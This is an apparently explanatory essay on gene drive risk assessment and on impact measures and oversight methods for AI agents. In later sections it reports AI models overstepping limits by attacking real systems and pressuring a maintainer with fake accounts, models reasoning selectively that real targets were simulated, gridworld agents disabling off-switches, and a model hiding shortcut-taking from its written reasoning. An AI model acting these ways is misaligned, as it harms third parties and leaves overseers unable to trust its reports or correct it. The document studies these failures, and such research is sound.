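Wild malaria mosquitoes are so deadly that a modified mosquito could spread some additional disease and still do less harm overall. Similarly, a drive could damage an ecosystem and still do less damage than conventional control, if that control includes insecticides that kill many other insects. A district that discovers a problem can stop spraying, but it may be unable to stop a drive. A fair comparison would cover the whole area the drive could reach and the whole time it might last.

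The standard also affects which harms are attributed to the drive. Connolly and colleagues point out that any effective, lasting and species-specific control method could set off the eight pathways that become more dangerous with success, so they attribute these possible harms to successful malaria control rather than to gene drives in particular. That is logical, but it doesn't make the harms less foreseeable, and it matters little to the people affected whether another method could have hurt them in the same way.

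A developer assessing the fly could choose a convenient comparator. The fly may look safer than herbicide in its first year, because herbicide kills native vines wherever crews spray it. It may look worse than clearing the imported vine by hand or leaving the vine alone. An AI agent should include several comparisons in its file and explain why each is relevant. If the file contains only the most favorable one, an investigator should ask whether the agent considered the others.

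### Three sets of official advice

In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, but enough promise to justify laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. They recommended ecological risk assessments that estimate the probability of immediate and long-term effects. Estimating probabilities goes further than listing pathways, but it makes correlated steps and missing pathways a more serious problem.

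The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union, examined whether its guidelines for genetically modified insects also covered gene drives. In 2020, its experts concluded that the guidelines were an adequate basis but insufficient in some areas, and called for more guidance. A developer who followed these guidelines exactly could therefore still have overlooked a gap that the authority had publicly identified.

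The advice with the widest international reach comes from the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling and movement of living modified organisms. Its member countries set up an expert group to write the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024), which focuses on mosquitoes. The guidance covers the process from problem formulation through testing to monitoring after release. Experience with modified crops is a limited guide, according to the guidance, because gene drives usually target wild organisms, which vary more genetically than domesticated ones and may live in environments that scientists understand less well.

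Countries "welcomed" the guidance in 2024 but did not endorse it. Sirinathsinghji (2026), in *Driving Harm, Reversing Precaution*, describes this wording as a compromise with countries that wanted only to acknowledge the guidance, some of which doubted that it was precautionary enough. Because the guidance is voluntary, a developer who departs from it doesn't necessarily break any rule. But the guidance is public evidence of what people in the field know. An AI agent that proposed a gene drive mosquito now could hardly claim that a harm listed there was unforeseeable.

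### The dispute over pathways to harm

Eva Sirinathsinghji, a biosafety researcher who works with civil society groups, accepts that problem formulation can be broad and open to the public. In an analysis published by the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, she objects to the version in the Cartagena guidance, where assessors choose plausible pathways and then test only those. She thinks this lets them decide in advance which risks they will see.

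She prefers to start by comparing the whole modified organism with its unmodified relatives and looking for any difference that might matter. Her main example is crops that make toxins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* to kill caterpillars. Assessors had argued that they could rule out harm to beetles because of how the toxins were thought to work, but later research linked some of them to such harm. The assessors had treated ruling out one mechanism as ruling out the harm itself.

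Her claim that the method ignores unintended changes is less convincing. Three of the 46 pathways concern mutations that the drive's molecular cutter might accidentally cause elsewhere in the mosquito's DNA, and many others concern possible changes in the mosquito's body or behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Her criticism of the toxicity testing is stronger, because the plan focuses on the proteins that the drive adds. Feeding those proteins to another animal would not reveal a harmful change elsewhere in the mosquito.

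Alan Raybould and Philip Macdonald, whom Sirinathsinghji quotes, defended this kind of selection in a 2018 paper on modified crops. They argued that assessors should be "strongly biased toward hypotheses that help decision-making", because two organisms will always differ in some ways and most differences are trivial. Some apparent differences will also arise by chance. If researchers compare 1,000 traits and use the usual 5% threshold for each, they should expect about 50 apparent differences even if the organisms are identical.

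Sirinathsinghji suspects that the companies that promoted the method mainly wanted to do fewer tests. She quotes a 2006 paper by Raybould, which described the aim as finding the "minimum quantity of data" needed to demonstrate safety. She also reports that Paraguay's regulator adopted the approach for modified crops and cut the time for a decision from two years to three months. The time saved doesn't show whether officials had stopped collecting useless data or had started missing things.

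The case for a broad search is stronger for gene drives than for crops, because a missed effect may be permanent, while a false alarm adds some months of testing. It makes sense to use both methods, first checking the whole organism for unexpected changes and then writing out pathways to harm to find out which changes matter.

Sirinathsinghji also argues that the method "reverses precaution", because assessors assume there is no risk until someone identifies a pathway. This is only partly true of the approach that Connolly and colleagues describe, since the developer still needs evidence to dismiss any pathway on the list. But nobody has to test a pathway that is missing from the list, so critics have to think of the harm and show that it is plausible.

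Her point about rare disasters is also important. Older guidance under the protocol treats the likelihood and the size of a harm separately, so an unlikely disaster can still count as a high risk. The 2024 guidance states that one highly unlikely step makes the whole pathway "equally unlikely". That follows from the rule about the least likely step, but it doesn't justify discarding the pathway, because a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a species may matter more than a one-in-ten chance of one bad season for a common plant.

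The definition of the target can also hide a risk. Connolly and colleagues counted all nine species of the *Anopheles gambiae* group as targets because the drive could spread among them through interbreeding, though only three are major carriers of malaria. If the drive suppressed one of the other six, the researchers would count that as an expected result, not as harm to a non-target species. They say there is no evidence that the group plays a key role in ecosystems. Christophe Boëte, in a 2025 paper that Sirinathsinghji quotes, objects that the species differ ecologically and may have important roles. According to Sirinathsinghji, the expert group behind the Cartagena guidance rejected this redefinition but still referred readers to a paper that uses it.

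She also reports a possible conflict of interest in that group. One member was affiliated with a leading gene drive project and, according to civil society members, had not disclosed the affiliation. The same member led the first draft of the mosquito section and gave the only presentation on the pathways method. After complaints, a new co-lead substantially revised the section and added more risks, but the group kept the pathways method.

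Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. In a separate expert group on synthetic biology, one member disclosed being an inventor on an active gene drive patent, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026). The Convention's secretariat decided that none of the members' declared interests prevented them from taking part objectively. Disclosure at least lets others check the parts of the work that an interest might have influenced.

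Supporters say the guidance reflects good international practice. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports this research, describes it as science-based and flexible enough to judge each organism and use separately. Case-by-case assessment is a good answer to people who want one rule for all gene drives, but it doesn't address the complaint that assessors may leave a pathway out of a particular case.

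### Gene drive programmes in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced African programme suffered a serious setback in 2025 over mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. In July, Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies authorised a small release by the local Target Malaria team. Target Malaria (2025) reported that an ethics committee and the villages involved had also agreed. On 11 August, the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, modified to have almost only male offspring (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*).

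A week later, the authorities ordered the team to suspend all its work. On 22 August, the research ministry, which also supervised the biosafety agency, announced that it had ended the project throughout the country. Officials had sealed the buildings that held modified mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). Nakkazi (2025) reported in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* that officials also used insecticide against the males already released, and that the halt disrupted plans by scientists in Uganda.

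A local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, but Target Malaria's statement mentions no harm from it, so the halt is not evidence that the risk assessment was wrong. The halt does show that a project can lose political support even when it has permits and local consent. An AI agent planning a release that needs years of monitoring should account for the possibility that a government will end the project partway through.

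Work continues in Tanzania, where the Transmission Zero project at the Ifakara Health Institute is trying to develop mosquitoes that can't carry or transmit malaria parasites, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). This approach would avoid some of the pathways that begin with the mosquito's disappearance, but it would need its own list of possible harms. For example, the parasite might evolve to get around the change.

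International bodies have generally declined to ban gene drives. In 2018, countries meeting under the Convention on Biological Diversity chose to evaluate gene drive projects case by case, with input from local communities, according to Grens's *No Ban on Gene Drives*. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the policy but noted that it was "not a blanket endorsement" (*Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025*, 2025). In GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), critics called the vote a defeat for nature.

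Negotiators returned to the subject in summer 2026 but left much of a draft decision on synthetic biology unresolved, according to the Third World Network. In October, a UN conference in Yerevan adopted decisions on both synthetic biology and the risk assessment of living modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announces the decisions but does not give their terms. An investigator judging a later proposal should look up the terms, which may have changed what a competent assessor was expected to check.

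### What a complete file proves

If a dated file lists a harm, the people or the AI agent behind the file can't later claim that nobody had thought of it. Whether they were at fault depends on what they did next. Suppose the agent's file about the fly includes the pathway from egg-laying to the collapse of the native vine. The file supports a finding of honest mistake if the agent ran sound tests on that pathway, but helps to prove recklessness if the agent wrote "implausible" beside it without any evidence.

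This could give an agent or its developer a reason to record less. An investigator can counter that by comparing the file with lists that were public at the time. Host-range testing now routinely includes native relatives, so a file that doesn't mention the native vine is evidence of negligence.

The length of a risk assessment doesn't prove whether its list of possible harms was complete or whether a danger was hard to see. Mungomery knew enough in 1935 to write the cane toad's pathway to harm in a single line: toads spread, native predators attack them, and the toads' poison kills the predators.

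The length of a risk assessment is even weaker evidence of careful thought when an AI agent wrote it, because the agent could adapt the 46 published mosquito pathways to a new species in minutes. Better evidence would be a change that the analysis caused, such as an extra test, a different release site or a rejected candidate. The investigator should also check when the agent wrote the assessment, because an agent that had already recommended the fly could easily produce a list of dismissed risks afterwards.

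Even a file prepared honestly and carefully covers only the harms that someone thought of. To limit harms that no one thought of, the agent would have to avoid causing large changes that its task doesn't require, even if no one has listed them as harms.

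## Limiting side effects nobody listed: impact measures for AI agents

AI researchers have tried to build restraint into agents with an impact measure, a formula that penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The formula doesn't need a list of things to protect, so in principle it could discourage a harm that every assessor had missed.

Impact measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, breaking a vase in its path doesn't affect its reward. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, then another for scratched floors, and would still forget something. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which specifying a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would take a "prohibitively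 large amount of information." A river forest is much harder to describe than a room, because it holds thousands of species and biologists have studied only some of the connections between them.

### Reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the penalty a general form. After each action, the agent receives:

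total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

An impact measure compares the result of an action with a baseline state of the world. The deviation is a number for how far the result differs from the baseline, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The agent can still do something drastic if the reward for the task exceeds the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a vase in an agent's shortest path with the eggs in an omelette. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette, which a flat ban on irreversible changes would prevent.

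The simplest deviation is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Its flaw is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the other 99. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, depends on how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

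Here *s* is the state after the action, *b* is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. R(*s*, *x*) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from *s* to *x*, so it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. The measure counts only losses in reachability, not gains. The researchers tested both deviations in a gridworld, a small simulated room made of squares, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Agents with the simple deviation pushed the box into a corner, where it stuck permanently. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box where they could move it again.

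Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now and did its best afterwards. The division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ is again a weight. The extra goals need not matter to anyone. Wrecking an expensive machine would hinder almost any goal a factory robot might have, so a penalty based on random goals also tends to protect the goal the designer forgot. In the tests, five random goals were enough.

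This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on leaves it better able to pursue nearly every goal.

### Three baselines

The choice of baseline matters as much as how deviation from it is measured, and a bad baseline can make an agent do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the result with | Unwanted behaviour in tests |
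|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stopped a customer from eating |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase, then put it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either measure took the dish off the belt, because nobody can return an eaten dish to its starting position. An agent managing an island with this baseline might pull up the seedlings of a tree that had arrived naturally.

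The vase test rewards the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which in this test is a broken vase. With this baseline, the penalty continued for as long as the vase stayed whole, so several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent that had saved a bird species from extinction would have a similar incentive to let the birds die afterwards.

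Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive, because it penalises each action only once. Their measure passed all five of their gridworld tests with this baseline, while relative reachability in its original form passed three. Agents using relative reachability put the vase back, and they disabled an off-switch that would have ended the task. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the inaction baseline and to counting only losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if both are changed.

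The stepwise baseline also removes some useful incentives. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the full penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. An agent penalized this way would have no reason to take down a temporary fence in a forest. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers still need a baseline that allows this kind of cleanup without encouraging agents to undo their own work.

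The gridworlds in these early experiments are very small. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and an island with 100 species, each present or absent, has about 10³⁰ states. Attainable utility preservation avoids that calculation because it needs only a modest number of goals. But the agents that passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests had a perfect model of their gridworld, which nobody has for an island.

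### The toad decision as a small model

Suppose beetles are destroying the sugar cane on an island, and an agent has the same choice that Queensland's sugar scientists faced in 1935. The agent's model has three states, and each action leads from one to another as follows.

| State now | Do nothing | Spray | Release toads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beetles** (many beetles, no toads) | Beetles | Sprayed | Toads |
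| **Sprayed** (few beetles, no toads) | Beetles | Sprayed | Toads |
| **Toads** (few beetles, toads everywhere) | Toads | Toads | Toads |

The island starts in the Beetles state. This year, the task reward is 10 for releasing toads, 6 for spraying (which costs more), and 0 for doing nothing. Without a penalty, the agent releases the toads.

Relative reachability measures the share of states that an action puts out of reach. From Beetles, the agent can reach all three states. It still can after spraying, because the beetles return within a year if nobody sprays again. After a release it can never leave Toads, so the other two states are out of reach. The deviation is therefore 2/3 for releasing and 0 for spraying. With a weight of 9, releasing scores 10 − 9 × 2/3 = 4 and spraying still scores 6, so the agent sprays. The choice of baseline makes no difference at this first step, because doing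 nothing leaves the island as it was.

This example of attainable utility preservation uses three random goals, each of which gives every state an arbitrary yearly score. For simplicity, Qᵢ is the best yearly score on goal i that the agent could sustain indefinitely.

| Random goal | Score in Beetles | Score in Sprayed | Score in Toads | Best score without release | Best score after release | Change |
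|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The changes add up to 0.9 and the best scores without a release add up to 2.4, so the scaled penalty for releasing is 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375. Spraying again has no penalty. With a weight of 12, releasing scores 10 − 12 × 0.375 = 5.5, so the agent sprays instead.

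The model included nothing about poison or the goannas and snakes that the real toads killed, yet both measures steered the agent away from the release because it was permanent. Impact measures are attractive for ecological work mainly because they can discourage a harmful action even when nobody has listed the harm.

If the agent's model leaves out the spread of the toads and instead has them eat beetles for a year and then die out, doing nothing from Toads leads back to Beetles, and spraying leads to Sprayed. The agent can then reach every state after a release, so the deviation is 0. It can also do as well as before on each random goal, so the other penalty is 0 too. Releasing the toads scores the full 10, so the agent releases them. A higher weight wouldn't help, because both penalties are 0. The result is the same if the model has no Toads state and treats a release as a cheap kind of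 spraying.

An impact measure penalises only the effects that the agent's model can represent. If the model leaves out the spread of the toads, the measure doesn't penalise it, and the toads spread on the real island anyway. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the agent has to use its own imperfect model to work out both the baseline and the deviation. They consider this problem as important as the choice of baseline or deviation, and found little research on it.

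Still, applying the measure takes less knowledge than listing harms. To list the toad's harm, someone had to think of native predators eating it and being poisoned, while the penalty required only the basic knowledge that released toads breed and can't be recalled.

The measure's insensitivity to detail is also a weakness. A fly that eats only the imported vine and a fly that also eats the native vine will both establish permanently, so they get the same penalty unless the model includes what each fly eats. An impact measure can therefore help an agent choose between a permanent release and a temporary one, but it can't replace host-range tests when the choice is between two insects.

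The agent may also be unsure whether the toads will spread. If it puts the chance at 10%, the average deviation is only 0.067. At a weight of 9, the penalty is 0.6 points, and the agent releases the toads. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also computes the penalty from the agent's beliefs, but sets the weights so far apart that no task reward can outweigh a noticeable impact. An agent built this way would not release the toads, and would probably also reject every classical biological control, since such releases are meant to be permanent.

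The island model makes the problem look too easy in one respect. Its action is "release", but an agent advising a department only writes a report. If the agent's model ends with the report, the penalty is zero, since anyone can delete a report. The model has to include the officials who might act on the report and the flies they would then release. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in measures that limit an agent's own power. The agent can create another agent or persuade a person to act for it.

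### Problems in a living ecosystem

**Choosing the weight.** In a more realistic version of relative reachability, a state counts for less if it takes longer to reach. If each year's delay multiplies R by 0.9, spraying has a deviation of 0.033 and releasing toads has one of 0.633. The agent then releases toads at weights below about 6.7, sprays at weights from there up to 180, and does nothing above that. This wide safe range exists only because spraying is available. If the government banned the insecticide, the agent could not reach Sprayed whether or not it released toads, so a release would make only one of the three states unreachable, a deviation of 1/3. The agent would release toads at weights below 30 and do nothing above that, so no weight would be both safe and useful.

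Designers often start with a high weight on the impact penalty and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when an agent has left the safe range, because the agent may have information about long-term effects that they lack. The method is less dangerous for an agent that only proposes releases, provided that someone who understands ecology reads the proposals before anyone acts on them.

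**Delayed effects.** Suppose the island model has a fourth state, "Toads, no predators", which follows Toads a year later. Just after a release, the agent can no longer reach two of the four states, so the deviation is 1/2. This is lower than the original 2/3, even though the model now contains more harm, because the measure counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

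They also compare how the world would develop from each starting point if the agent did nothing more. By that comparison, the agent also loses the state in which toads and predators live together, and the deviation rises to nearly 3/4. This works only if the simulation runs long enough. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead, which is enough in a gridworld. At one step per year, a nine-step simulation would have missed the thistle weevil's attack on Platte thistle, which took more than 20 years to begin.

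Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after the action being assessed. An agent planning a jump would have to assess it without the landing. Likewise, a planned release followed by years of trapping would be penalized as if no trapping followed.

**Required and useful effects.** The purpose of releasing the fly is to establish it permanently, but the formula counts its presence as impact. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, as with the omelette, but it will then also outweigh the penalty for an equally large side effect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. A forest agent could similarly prefer losing one rare vine to changing the numbers of fifty common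 plants.

A measure that penalises every change would also penalise good ones, such as the return of native birds after an agent clears the imported vine. The designer could choose extra goals that reflect what people value, but would then have to list what matters after all. Some list may be unavoidable. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that if an AI system's actions slightly shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years, a measure based on displaced mass would count that shift as a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

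**Ecosystems that change by themselves.** If the imported vine would have smothered the native vine within 20 years anyway, a fly that kills the native vine sooner barely changes the long-run result, so the penalty largely disappears. The formula thus repeats the problem of the convenient comparator. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example in which a car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so the driver gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

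Small disturbances also grow. Releasing 5,000 flies changes what a few birds eat, and after some years the forest differs in many small ways from how it would have been without them. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent with an accurate model would get a large penalty for any action, so it would do nothing unless the designer set the penalty's weight too low to prevent real harm. They take a possible solution from earlier work by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. Random differences between the birds would then mostly cancel out, while the loss of the native vine would still count toward the penalty.

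**Whose options count.** Both measures protect what the agent can do, a criticism that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes of attainable utility preservation and a related method. If the agent could replant the native vine from a seed bank, losing the vine would bring only a small penalty, because the agent could still reach a state with native vines. But the insects that live on the vine and the people downstream would be harmed before the agent replanted it.

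### Adjusting the weight after each mistake

The early measures needed numbers that a language-model agent doesn't have, such as its best possible reward on every extra goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, replace those numbers with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that can give a proposed action a score. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing, and rates how useful each one is. The system then picks the action with the highest value of:

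usefulness − λ × Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the fallback|

An action gets a large penalty if the overseers score it very differently from the fallback, whether or not they agree on what would be good.

The main innovation is that nobody has to choose the right weight in advance. The designer chooses α, an acceptable rate of harmful actions, and the system updates the weight after each one:

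new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and η sets the size of the steps. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset a harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions near one in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *n* actions is at most:

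α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / n

Here λ_safe is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the fallback. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system faces, so future situations need not resemble past ones. It assumes that the fallback is harmless, that the overseers can distinguish it from every other action, and that the system learns the true loss after every action.

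The researchers tested the system on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes of increasing thoroughness. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix alongside four random files from the project. The researchers didn't tell the reviewers what kinds of flaw to expect.

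| Setting | Chosen fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, and weak reviewers constrained a stronger agent. At the 5% target, however, the system solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than it would have by always choosing the minimal fix. The agent lost less performance in a text adventure game where players can lie, steal and kill. With a 10% target, the violation rate was 10.9%, down from 21.5% without oversight, and the agent kept about 90% of its reward.

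Overman and Bayati's gridworld comparison is closer to ecology. An agent crosses a grid that holds eight species, plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and harms whatever is in each square it enters. The researchers compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one. At nearly the same violation rate, the agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward (70 against 62). Over two sample runs, it did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19) and more in total (116 against 107). The researchers defend the winter result as the right trade because each square held fewer animals. The system controls how many steps do harm, regardless of how much harm each step does, so the loss of one beetle would count the same as the loss of a whole population.

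The guarantee is also very weak for rare decisions. Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.3, and the weight starts at 0 and would have to reach 3 to be safe. The bound is 8.7% after 300 actions, but for 11 or fewer it is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The worldwide record of weed control up to 2008 contains only 457 released species, and no agent is likely to propose 300 successful candidates.

Late evidence weakens the guarantee further. If an agent somehow made 20 releases a year and each harm took seven years to appear, Overman and Bayati's bound for delayed feedback would be about 55% after 300 releases. They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It also assumes a harmless fallback, which is doubtful here because doing nothing lets the imported vine smother the forest. The method would be much better suited to frequent decisions with quick results, such as advice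 on when to spray a field.

### Whether leaving out an impact measure is negligent

A developer who builds an agent without an impact measure is probably not negligent for that reason alone. The measures have been tested in gridworlds, software and text games but not in real ecosystems, and researchers still disagree about which baseline to measure impact against. A competent developer could reasonably decide that they weren't ready to use.

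Published rules for AI models would make it much harder for a developer to claim that nobody knew side effects were a problem. OpenAI's rules for its models (OpenAI, 2025) list controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage from errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says agents should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A model specification quoted in *SIGMA* (2026) goes further and tells the model to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when the consequences may be irreversible. Written rules may not be enough, since models' caution can be uneven. In *HarvestBench* (2026), every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals when sparing them had a price.

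Developers can also put limits outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and a widely used standard for labelling software tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels are only advisory. A bigger problem in the fly case is that these safeguards apply only when an agent uses a tool. An agent that recommends a release may use only a word processor, and the department then carries out the irreversible release itself.

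Before recommending a release, the agent should state which of the release's effects nobody could undo, how far they could spread, and whether a temporary alternative exists. This precaution is simpler than any formula and takes minutes, so under Lord Reid's point about easy precautions in the second *Wagon Mound* case, a reasonable developer or agent could not leave it out. Lindner and colleagues sensibly suggest treating a high penalty from an imperfect measure as a signal to ask the designer for guidance. For the fly, a high penalty could trigger a further host-range test or an outside review without forbidding the release.

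An investigator also has to ask whether the missing measure would have changed anything. One way to find out is to calculate the penalty from the agent's model as it stood on the day of the recommendation. If the model included the spread of the fly, the penalty would have been large, and the lack of any such check contributed to the harm. If the model had the flies dying out after a year, the penalty would have been zero and the formula would have approved the release. Any fault would then lie in the inquiry that left such a basic fact out of the model.

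For the same reason, a low score is not a defence by itself. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent with an impact penalty has an incentive to alter its own model so that it predicts less impact. Suppose the agent's model included the spread of the fly on Monday, when the agent calculated a high penalty, but no longer included it on Tuesday, despite no new evidence. Tuesday's low score would count against the agent, because Monday's model shows that the agent had already registered the risk.

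## Finding out what the AI foresaw and whether it acted on it

To tell recklessness from negligence, an investigator has to establish whether the agent recognised the risk. Few agents will leave proof as clear as a prediction they later dropped, but evidence can come from the reasoning the agent wrote while working, its answers to later questions, its forecasts, and its behaviour when investigators replay the decision with one fact changed.

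In 2026, several AI models attacked real computer systems during security tests, and investigators had to work out whether the models knew the targets were real. Nobody has publicly investigated an ecological decision this way, so the investigators' findings are the best available guide to how much to trust each kind of evidence.

### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's computers and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models broke into outside systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed.

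In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, in effect honest mistakes, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now found "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read evidence selectively to justify their actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. "Recklessness" here describes the models' behavior and does not establish whether they were aware of the risk, which recklessness in the legal sense requires.

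In a separate incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Its full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

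### What the agent wrote while it worked

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the fly agent had written "the native vine may be a host, but a test would miss the deadline", an investigator would need little other evidence.

Mythos 5 came close to this in the incident that Anthropic studied. It wrote that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet. In the next step, it wrote that going ahead on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. Within the same few lines, it excused ignoring that risk by concluding that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

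Anthropic tested the excuse by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. An investigator could run the same test for the fly by giving fresh copies of the agent only the old feeding record and asking what it implies for the native vine. If the copies recognize a warning that the working agent missed, the agent could understand the record, and something about the job distorted its reading.

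That still leaves open whether the agent was confused or was finding reasons to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at the direction of the errors, listing 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in the other direction. If every doubtful reading in the fly's file favours release, that is also evidence that the agent was finding reasons to continue.

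Written reasoning is weakest as evidence when it doesn't mention a risk. In the UK replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real harm. The model may still have considered the risk in the other runs.

A training run at Google shows why that conclusion is unsafe. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good score without doing the task as intended, accidentally covered a model's written reasoning as well as its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts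 without mentioning them at the start of the run, and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

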